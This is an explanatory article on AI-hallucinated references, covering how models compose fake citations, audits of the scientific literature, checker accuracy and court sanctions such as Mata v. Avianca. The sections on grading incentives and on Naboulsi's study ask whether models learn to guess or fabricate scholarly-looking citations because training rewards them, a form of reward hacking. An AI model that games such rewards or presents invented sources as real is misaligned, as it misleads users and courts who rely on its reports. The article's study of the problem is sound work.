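# Hallucinated references: fabricated AI citations and the norm of checking sources

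## What is a hallucinated reference, and do current models still produce them?

A hallucinated reference is a citation, generated by a language model, to a work that does not exist. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting it piece by piece. When a user asks for sources, they can produce a correctly formatted entry with authors, title, journal, year and identifier for an article that nobody wrote. They can also invent court decisions, books and official reports. The problem became widely known in 2023, when a US court fined the lawyers in Mata v. Avianca over invented cases. It has since spread to the scientific literature, where *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) found a sharp rise in references to nonexistent works.

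A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist, whether a person or a model invented it. A hallucinated reference is a fabricated reference that came from a model. Studies and news reports often count two other faults along with hallucinated references. A corrupted reference leads to a real work but gets some details wrong, such as the authors or the year. An unsupported citation may have every detail right, but the real work it names does not support the claim.

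One entry can show all three. The paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, has this correct entry:

> Kalai, A. T., Nachum, O., Vempala, S. S. and Zhang, E. (2025). Why Language Models Hallucinate.

A reference to the paper by Kalai and colleagues is corrupted if its last three authors are replaced with "Morrison, J. and Patel, R.", though a search for the title still leads to the paper. It is fabricated if it keeps the real authors but changes the title to "Citation Drift in Calibrated Text Generators", which is made up for this illustration. Even a correct reference becomes an unsupported citation if it is attached to the sentence "every language model must hallucinate", because Kalai and colleagues argue that a system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate. A catalogue search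 is enough to expose the fabricated reference, but someone has to read the paper to catch the unsupported citation.

The line between corrupted and fabricated references is not always clear. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) treats a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the reference still points to the intended work, and as a fabrication if it points to a different real work. Other studies draw the line elsewhere, which is one reason to be careful when comparing the rates they report.

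Fabricated references also predate language models. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, by the librarian Tay, discusses one that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Its supposed authors had published on similar topics in 2019 and 2020, but the cited work does not exist. Tay cautions that a chatbot may not be the cause, though most people who saw the example probably blamed one. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so one author's mistake can become an entry that later authors copy. A fabricated reference alone is therefore weak evidence that the author who cited it used AI.

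### How a model composes a reference

A model without retrieval writes citations from statistical patterns learned in training, without searching a database or the web. When asked for a source on vaccine safety, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. An author's surname comes early, usually one that appears near the topic in the training text. The surname affects which co-authors are likely to follow, the names affect the likely title, and the title affects the likely journal and year. The same process produces both real references and ones that only resemble them.

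Identifiers are especially hard for models to reproduce correctly. A model can produce a plausible title from the topic, but it can't work out a paper's PMID, its record number in the biomedical database PubMed, from anything in the paper. Much the same is true of many DOIs, the permanent codes that lead to the records of published works. Unless the model learned the exact string in training, it generates a different one in the same format.

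As a small demonstration, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave a title about boosting and online algorithms, dated 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three titles were plausible for a machine learning researcher, but every title and year was wrong.

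The pattern of errors also fits this account. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the referenced work could be found, the journal, year and first author were mostly correct, but the other authors were often invented, which made these corrupted references. The same study gave models 50 published passages that had contained a known fabricated reference. The models' references bore little resemblance to the published fabrications, with a mean title similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 and identifiers that almost never matched. In this test, the models were apparently composing new references rather than repeating old fabrications from their training text.

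How often a fact appears in training matters a great deal. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for arbitrary facts, meaning facts such as birthdays that no pattern predicts. The bound concerns base models, which have learned from a large body of text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. It rests on the singleton rate, *sr*, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

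error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. For birthdays *E* is 364. With a billion examples the two middle terms together come to about 0.01, so if 20% of the birthdays appear once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 19% of birthday questions wrong. The intuition goes back to Alan Turing: the number of things seen exactly once is a good guide to how much remains unseen.

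This theorem applies only imperfectly to references. In its forerunner, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala pointed out that publications tend to appear more than once in training data, so the statistics of pretraining do not force a model to invent them. An obscure article mentioned in two or three bibliographies is still close to the case of a fact seen only once. For other publications, there must be another reason why a model outputs a doubtful reference instead of "I don't know".

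Kalai and colleagues explain this by the way models are graded. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* from guessing and 0 from abstaining, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero, even at one chance in a thousand. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined graded this way. Developers who optimise for such scores therefore select for models that guess.

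The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. If a model has a 30% chance of giving the right reference, its expected score from answering is 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading the expected score would be 0.3, and the model should answer.

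This argument about incentives does not establish that grading causes fabricated references in particular. Naboulsi, who works at the consultancy Sparq, tested a related idea with 900 questions about law, medicine and computational science. The questions asked for well-known works, obscure works or works that do not exist. The study compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, at successive stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and produce answers people prefer. Adding a request for citations to the prompt raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the three original base models. A request for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not account for the result.

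Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the works existed. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. These results are what we would expect if training rewards text for looking scholarly. But Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be concentrated where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it was not. The figures could also be the same if the models were simply following the request for sources. The paper's answer is "possibly, but not proven", which seems right, since none of its experiments changed the reward during training.

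### What retrieval repairs

Retrieval lets a model copy the authors, title and identifier from a record it has found, and a failed search gives it a reason to decline the request. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that searches a local document collection and the web, and reports a test with 100 requests about papers that were either fabricated or absent from the collection. The system declined 98 requests with one Qwen model and 100 with another, and with these two models it never substituted a real paper from the collection. It declined only 72 with a third model, so the result also depends on the model used.

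The model also has to use the search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models with web search available. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. On the prompts where GPT-5.3-chat did search, turning search off lowered the factuality of its answers from 3.50 to 2.81 on a five-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher on factuality without search. So users can't assume that a chatbot with a search function found a given reference by searching, or that searching improved its answer.

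Errors can enter later still, between the search result and the finished text. In "deep research" systems, some agents search, some take notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source systems of this kind. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose in the orchestrator. Roughly 31% of these were statements that its inputs did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as a missing source or an incomplete set of sources. Agents that summarised one document at a time made far fewer errors. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and giving it source snippets in place of another agent's notes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by 5%.

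Legal research tools show the same limit. Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial products that search legal databases before answering and reported hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. Naboulsi lists these among fabrication rates, but the measure was broader. Magesh and colleagues counted any answer that misstated the law or cited a real source for a proposition it does not support, so their figures are not the share of cited cases that were invented.

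### Early and current error rates

Early studies found high rates of outright fabrication. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and searched for each cited work. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. In another experiment that year, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that 47% of the references in AI-generated medical content were fabricated. People still quote these figures, but they are out of date for the leading models.

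The best evidence for that is a Stanford study, *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Queen and Zou sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely produced fabricated references, although some other models still did. They class 44% of the 50 findings as "expired", including the one about fabricated citations. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary published the next day, interprets the case study as showing that current frontier models fabricate references at a rate at or near zero.

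Queen and Zou call a finding "expired" when the fitted trend has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less, so a finding of 55% would expire at a rate of 11%. They note that the effect can remain strong in individual models even after a finding has expired, and they class hallucination in niche domains as only weakened.

However, results differed about tenfold across the 26 models in the biomedical test, published two months earlier. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* concludes that no single rate can describe the models as a class. When a developer had supplied several sizes of model, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. Newer models may do better partly because their training data is more recent. The two studies are compatible, since the leading models have nearly stopped inventing references in the tasks tested,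 but many people use other models.

Among agents that search, unsupported citations have become more common than fabricated ones. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tested three open-weight models with ten search tools on open biomedical research questions and audited the 4,863 citations they produced. About 35 of the identifiers, or 0.7%, led to no record. A first pass had overstated the number more than tenfold because it counted temporary database failures as missing records. Identifiers were real in 99.6% of cases for Qwen3.6, 99.8% for DeepSeek-V4 and only 84.7% for GLM-5.1, whose fabrications were mostly clinical trial registration numbers.

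Jeong then had a language model read the title and abstract behind each real identifier and judge whether the work supported the claim. By that test, 15.9% of the real citations pointed to the wrong paper. In one case, a model gave a roughly correct figure for the efficacy of mRNA vaccines against symptomatic COVID-19, about 91%, but cited PMID 34407296, an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. With a second judge model from a different developer, the rate was 10.6%, and non-expert humans flagged fewer citations than the models did in a preliminary check. Experts have not yet settled the rate, but by the two models' estimates, about four to six of every 40 real references would point to the wrong paper.

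These results do not hold in every field. Jeong contrasts them with those of Son and colleagues (2026), who found that almost 54% of the references in a set of AI-generated mathematical texts were fabricated.

Even if each reference has only a 0.7% chance of being fabricated, a list of 40 has about a 25% chance of containing at least one fabrication. This assumes the chances are independent, so the probability of no fabrications is 0.993^40, or about 0.755.

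Assuming independence is unrealistic because fabrications cluster. Jeong's confidence interval for GLM-5.1 implies a sample of about 150 citations, so that model would account for about 23 of the 35 fabrications. At that rate, a list of 40 citations from GLM-5.1 would almost certainly contain at least one fabrication. The chance would be about 15% for Qwen3.6 and about 8% for DeepSeek-V4. If each list came from one model, and the models were used in the same proportions as in the audit, only about 12% of lists would contain a fabrication. That is half the figure calculated by assuming independence, but the affected lists would contain more fabrications. Clustering within a list has the same effect, since a bibliography on an obscure topic, or one full of trial numbers, repeatedly exposes the model to the same weakness. A bibliography with one fabricated entry is therefore likely to contain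 others.

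## How many fabricated references are in the scientific literature, and how are they found?

Two audits from 2026, each covering about 2.5 million papers, reached very different totals. One estimated that 146,932 hallucinated references entered four collections of papers in 2025 alone. The other identified 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers published over a little more than three years. The two teams counted different things, which probably explains most of the gap.

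### An estimate from 111 million references

The larger figure comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhenyue Zhao, Yin and four colleagues. They checked 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers without waiting for journal review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. They wanted to estimate how many references in a whole collection are hallucinated without judging individual references.

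Their pipeline works on titles:

1. Software extracts each paper's reference list and the title in each reference.
2. It searches for the title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of publications. This step matched 95.1% of the references.
3. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, removes entries that are probably not academic references, which leaves 2.33% unmatched. A second search with cleaned-up titles brings this down to 1.54%.
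4. The software looks up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Those it still can't verify are the unmatched references.

Some unmatched references are real works with garbled titles, or works that the databases do not cover. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so that level is taken as the rate of ordinary failures, and the estimate of fabricated references is the excess above it. If 1% of references had been unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% were unmatched now, the estimate would be 0.4%.

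| Collection | References checked | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The annual figure of 146,932 is based on the assumption that these trends continued to the end of 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central. The PubMed Central sample averages fewer than 300,000 references a month, and 0.27% of that is about 800, so the estimate must involve scaling the sample result up roughly tenfold. Such scaling is reasonable for a random sample, but the headline number depends heavily on it.

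The method probably undercounts. It accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it consistently, so a ghost reference of the kind Tay described would pass as real. Such entries have multiplied since 2024. The method could also overcount if ordinary failures have become more common, for instance because authors now cite more works that the databases lack. But it would be odd for that to happen at about the same time in four collections covering different fields and using different file formats.

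Most of the growth is in papers with only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which unmatched references make up at most a tenth of the list rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which they make up half or more rose by 0.1 points. Before 2023, last authors on affected papers had published less than their counterparts on comparable papers, by 62% on arXiv, 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central, but by 2025 they had largely caught up. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates.

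Hallucinated references disproportionately name prominent researchers. When a name in a hallucinated arXiv reference matched a real person, that person had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers credited in real references from the same month and field. Men's names were also somewhat overrepresented. This fits how models compose references, using names that are common in their training text.

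Existing safeguards stop only some of these references. Yin and colleagues found that the hallucination rate in 30,981 manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators was 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones, but they estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations pass moderation, which is not designed to check reference lists. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in those versions.

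The second figure covers only papers that a journal eventually published, so it shows that journals rarely correct the reference lists of papers they accept, but not how many papers they reject. Journals may be better at rejecting papers with fabricated references. The head of the checking company Grounded AI reports in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in Nature, that its tool flags about ten times as many potentially problematic citations in submissions as in publications.

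### The count in The Lancet

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University began studying fabricated references after a chatbot put one in a commentary he wrote. He had checked the citations, but a journal editor found the fabricated one, he told the reporter Lin Zichen in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), an interview in Chinese. He and his colleagues then audited the open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 and published the results as a letter to The Lancet.

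The papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier (PMID). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the next steps. Software fetched the record behind each identifier and compared it with the details in the citing paper. A series of filters then removed harmless mismatches, such as abbreviated titles. The team searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the remaining references, and classed a reference as fabricated if none of them had the work. If the work existed under a different identifier, the team recorded a reference error, called a corrupted reference here.

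In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, about ten times the 2023 level. Reports of a twelvefold rise refer to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in late 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

Sources differ on the total. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), an announcement from Topaz's own school, gives 4,046 references in 2,810 papers, and CIDRAP gives the same number. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives 4,406, which is almost certainly the same figure with two digits swapped.

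About 91% of the affected papers had one or two fabricated references, and 246 papers had three or more. This is still strong clustering, because if the 4,046 fabrications had been spread at random across 2.47 million papers, we would expect no paper to have three. In the worst case, a paper on a narrow topic in urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, and all 18 named real urologists as authors.

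### Why the totals differ

The two audits' fabrication rates per reference differ by a factor of about twenty. The papers in the Lancet audit each had about 39 references with a PMID, so 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers is a rate of 0.013%. Yin and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central, a few months earlier, is 0.27%.

The two rates probably differ mainly because the Lancet audit excluded references without a PMID. A work that does not exist has no PubMed record, so a fabricated reference enters the audit only if a person or software has attached another work's identifier to it. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article made much the same point. The audit excluded 23% of all references for this reason, and the two rates would agree if a little over 1% of those were fabricated. That seems plausible, though neither team tested it.

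The Lancet team estimated that 91% of the references their system flagged really are fabricated, which implies about 360 false alarms among the 4,046. They did not estimate how many fabrications the system missed, a limit listed in Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). Their total is therefore best treated as a minimum. The larger total is an estimate for whole collections, and its accuracy depends on its baseline.

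Two experts raised other objections in Retraction Watch's article. One, Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, noted that the team had validated the system on 500 records but had published few details of the method. Her complaint is fair, because outsiders can't inspect the filter. It casts more doubt on the exact total than on the trend, because a constant rate of false alarms would not produce a tenfold rise.

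Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it did not separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from incidental ones. He also thinks inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations are a bigger problem than wholly invented ones. Jeong's finding that search agents produce far more unsupported citations than fabricated ones is consistent with this view. The objection also applies to Yin and colleagues, who checked only whether titles exist.

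### Smaller counts checked by hand

In their feature, Naddaf and Quill describe a check of more than 4,000 publications that five large publishers released in 2025. Grounded AI's tool ranked them by how suspicious their references were, and Nature's journalists examined the top 100. Of these, 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 had suspicious references that turned out to be genuine, and 13 remained unclear. If the same rate held for all of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected. That is probably too low, because the tool also flagged a few hundred other publications as risky and nobody checked those by hand. The rate of 1.6% is already about seven times the Lancet audit's figure for 2025, although the Nature check covers all subjects.

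Hallucinated references have risen similarly at computer science conferences. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three major conferences on language processing. They found hallucinated references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

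The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found 100 hallucinated references in 53 of them, or about 1%. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that 66 of these references were entirely invented and 27 mixed real and false details. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports a higher rate, with roughly one in twenty papers from the same conference containing at least two likely hallucinated references. Both counts include some real works with the wrong authors, so definitions alone are unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in how much each tool catches and how often it is wrong probably contribute too.

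### How far the evidence points to AI

The case for AI as the cause rests on timing and correlation, because neither large audit observed anyone using a language model. Yin and colleagues found that the share of references that could not be matched was flat for years and then climbed after ChatGPT appeared. Subfields of arXiv whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing also have more hallucinated references, with a correlation of 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. The same relationship holds between individual papers.

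A smaller study, *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026), compared the proceedings of four supercomputing conferences from 2021, before AI tools arrived, and 2025. It found no references with nonexistent titles in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. Some of the 38 were reworded titles of real papers. All four conferences required authors to disclose AI use, but none of the papers acknowledged using AI to generate citations.

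The Lancet audit is weaker evidence of cause because it starts in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has no earlier baseline. Topaz said that the study establishes the problem but not its cause, and he mentioned paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts, as another contributor. Language models and paper mills are compatible explanations, since paper mills can use language models too.

Both audits place the steepest rise in fabricated references in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and this delay has not been fully explained. Topaz and his colleagues attribute it to the 100 to 200 days between submission and publication. But arXiv papers appear without that wait, and fabricated references rose just as late there. Yin and colleagues suggest instead that the rise followed the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which find and insert citations for the user. This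 explanation fits the preprints better, though nobody has tested it directly.

The evidence makes AI the likely main cause of the overall rise, but it is much weaker as evidence that AI fabricated any single reference. One of the fabrications from NeurIPS had already appeared in the first version of another group's preprint. Ansari suspects that a model learned it from there, but the NeurIPS paper's authors could equally have copied it themselves. Sakai and colleagues warn that authors may also pick up hallucinated references from Google Scholar or reference management software.

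### How automated checkers work and fail

Most checkers split a reference into its parts, search one or more databases for the closest real work and measure the agreement. The tool that Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe has a language model extract the title, authors, journal and year, then queries Semantic Scholar. It scores the similarity of title, authors and journal from 0 to 100 and combines them:

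score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 means "partial" and anything lower means "likely hallucinated". A reference with a real paper's title but invented authors and an unrelated journal scores 60, which is "partial". If a field is missing, the title score replaces that field's score. The same title with no authors and no journal would therefore score 100 and be "verified".

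The tool rated 66 of the 100 fabricated references that GPTZero found in NeurIPS papers as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and 6 as verified. It detected most of them from the authors' names, because the titles often resembled those of real papers. The test included no correct references, so it doesn't measure how often the tool wrongly flags them.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Badalova and Mayr, of the GESIS institute in Cologne, ran five tools on 104 references that they had verified by hand. The set included correct references as well as 33 that were fabricated or otherwise faulty. The precision in the last column is calculated from their counts.

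| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Valid references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |

So even the most precise tool was wrong about nearly half of the references it flagged. The test covered only three documents, however, and some tools were designed for particular formats or fields. HalluCiteChecker, for example, searches only databases that centre on computing and related subjects. Russinovich and colleagues used RefChecker to produce the NeurIPS estimate of one paper in twenty. They added a web search for unresolved cases and ignored minor errors, but RefChecker's false alarms in this test are a reason to treat that estimate with some caution.

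Precision would be far lower on ordinary papers, because nearly a third of the test references were faulty, while the share in the literature is usually below 1%. Suppose a much better checker examines 10,000 references, of which 39 are fabricated, the rate estimated for arXiv. If it catches 95% of the fabrications and wrongly flags only 2% of the real references, it flags 37 fabricated references and 199 real ones, so fewer than one in six flags is correct. To reach 90% precision while still catching 95% of the fabrications, it could wrongly flag only about 4 in 10,000 real references.

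Most flags in published audits have also been false alarms. Sakai and colleagues inspected the 2,950 papers that their software had flagged and found a hallucinated reference in only 295. *Testing Our Foundations* found that 30 of 464 suspicious references were hallucinated.

In the most extreme case, İlter audited 50 survey papers about language models, reported that 17% of citations could not be resolved, and took this as a sign of widespread hallucination. After rechecking the result, İlter withdrew it in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026). None of the 939 flagged references was fabricated. A faulty search pattern had captured extra text after valid DOIs, making them appear broken. The software had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Working from the original source files, İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), including nine in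 those 16 papers.

A human therefore has to check the flags, and the papers with the most flags are a good place to start. Sakai and colleagues found a real hallucination in about 5% of papers with a single flagged reference and in 77% of those with four or more. Parsing errors and database gaps tend to produce isolated flags, while fabrications tend to cluster.

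## What happened when invented sources reached courts and governments?

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that sets a two-year limit. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused that limit.

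In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed how the brief came to be filed. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had little access to federal cases through his firm's database subscription, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". Its first answer contained no cases, but it produced them after he typed prompts such as "show me more cases". Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the decisions it cited.

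Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cited cases, and that the few they found did not support the argument. The court also searched for the cases, and in April it ordered LoDuca to supply copies of nine decisions. He got more time by falsely telling the court that he was on vacation. On 25 April he filed what he presented as full or partial copies of eight of the decisions, six of which ChatGPT had invented.

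One of the six, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a passenger's complaint about an overbooked flight. It cites several other decisions that do not exist, along with real ones that are irrelevant to the point at issue. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another, "Petersen v. Iran Air", cites itself as precedent.

Schwartz first admitted the source of the cases on 25 May, three weeks after the court threatened sanctions. On 22 June Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to send his opinion to Mata and to every judge named as the author of an invented decision. The same day, he dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

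The legal basis was Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which long predates language models. Anyone who presents a paper to a federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Castel wrote that a fake opinion is not existing law. The rule also covers "later advocating" a paper, so the duty continued after 1 March. The lawyers were still advocating the brief when they left it uncorrected after Avianca's reply.

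Their conduct after the challenge also mattered because Castel had to find bad faith before he could sanction them. When an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the paper, and after that the court need only find that the lawyer acted unreasonably. Castel had raised the matter himself, without that grace period, so precedent required the stricter finding. Sloppy research alone would not have been enough. But Schwartz had looked for "Varghese", failed to find it and kept quiet, which Castel treated as deliberately avoiding the truth. LoDuca's bad faith began earlier, when he signed the original brief without making any inquiry. Castel wrote that the record would look "quite different" if the two lawyers had come clean soon after the challenge.

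The penalty was modest because Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is needed to deter a repeat of the conduct. Castel gave weight to the lawyers' remorse, their clean records and the publicity they had already suffered. Avianca had also not asked for its costs.

### What the Charlotin database counts

The case does not seem to have deterred other lawyers. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting similar decisions in April 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put his total at 712 that December. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put it at 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November.

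Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions from dozens of countries. It includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-hallucinated material and discussed the AI use in more than a passing reference. Most entries involve fake citations, but false quotations, misdescribed cases and invented evidence also qualify. An opponent's unconfirmed allegation of AI use is not normally enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions. The database omits fabricated citations that nobody noticed or that a court passed over without comment.

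The total therefore counts decisions, and a single decision may concern one invented case or dozens. It is also not a count of penalties. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's October download and found that only 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no errors or escaped detection.

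Robert reports that the number of cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and the retests by Queen and Zou make that plausible. But the fall is probably smaller than it looks, because some cases are found late. The quarterly figures total 1,390, so if they cover the whole database, the other 944 of its 2,334 cases date from before 2026. The database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, which would mean Charlotin has since found about 230 older ones. He will probably find more from recent months too.

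The kind of error may also be changing. In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law (quoted in Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A false account of a real case is an unsupported citation, so some of the apparent improvement could be a shift towards errors that courts are less likely to notice.

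### Who files invented cases

Most of the people caught are representing themselves. They account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Vaquill's count, or 59%. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in October. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classes 64% of them as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers or law firms.

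Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* identified the 129 firms and public offices responsible for such filings in 114 US cases decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. Half were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%. Only 34 cases named the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of these, but paid specialist legal products also appeared, with Westlaw's tools in six cases and those of LexisNexis in three.

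These figures don't show that small firms are more likely to make the mistake, because Pfefferkorn describes the US profession as dominated by small and solo practices and had no count of how many briefs each kind of firm files. Still, her explanation that lawyers in small offices have heavy caseloads and little support is reasonable, and Schwartz's limited database subscription fits it well.

Pfefferkorn found no US prosecutors in the database for that period. But in November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The report, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), traces the precedent to an AI response that appeared during an internet search, so lawyers can pick up invented cases even if they never use a chatbot.

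### The range of sanctions in 2026

In Mississippi, both sides of a fee dispute between a lawyer and the City of Aberdeen filed briefs that cited invented cases. Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case in June and barred two of them from her district's courts for two years. *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (Mealey's, 2026) reports fines totaling $8,000. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* quotes Aycock's complaint about a "practice of blindly relying on technology".

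A federal judge in New York went further and imposed case-terminating sanctions, which end a case without a trial on the merits, so clients can lose because of what their lawyer filed. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

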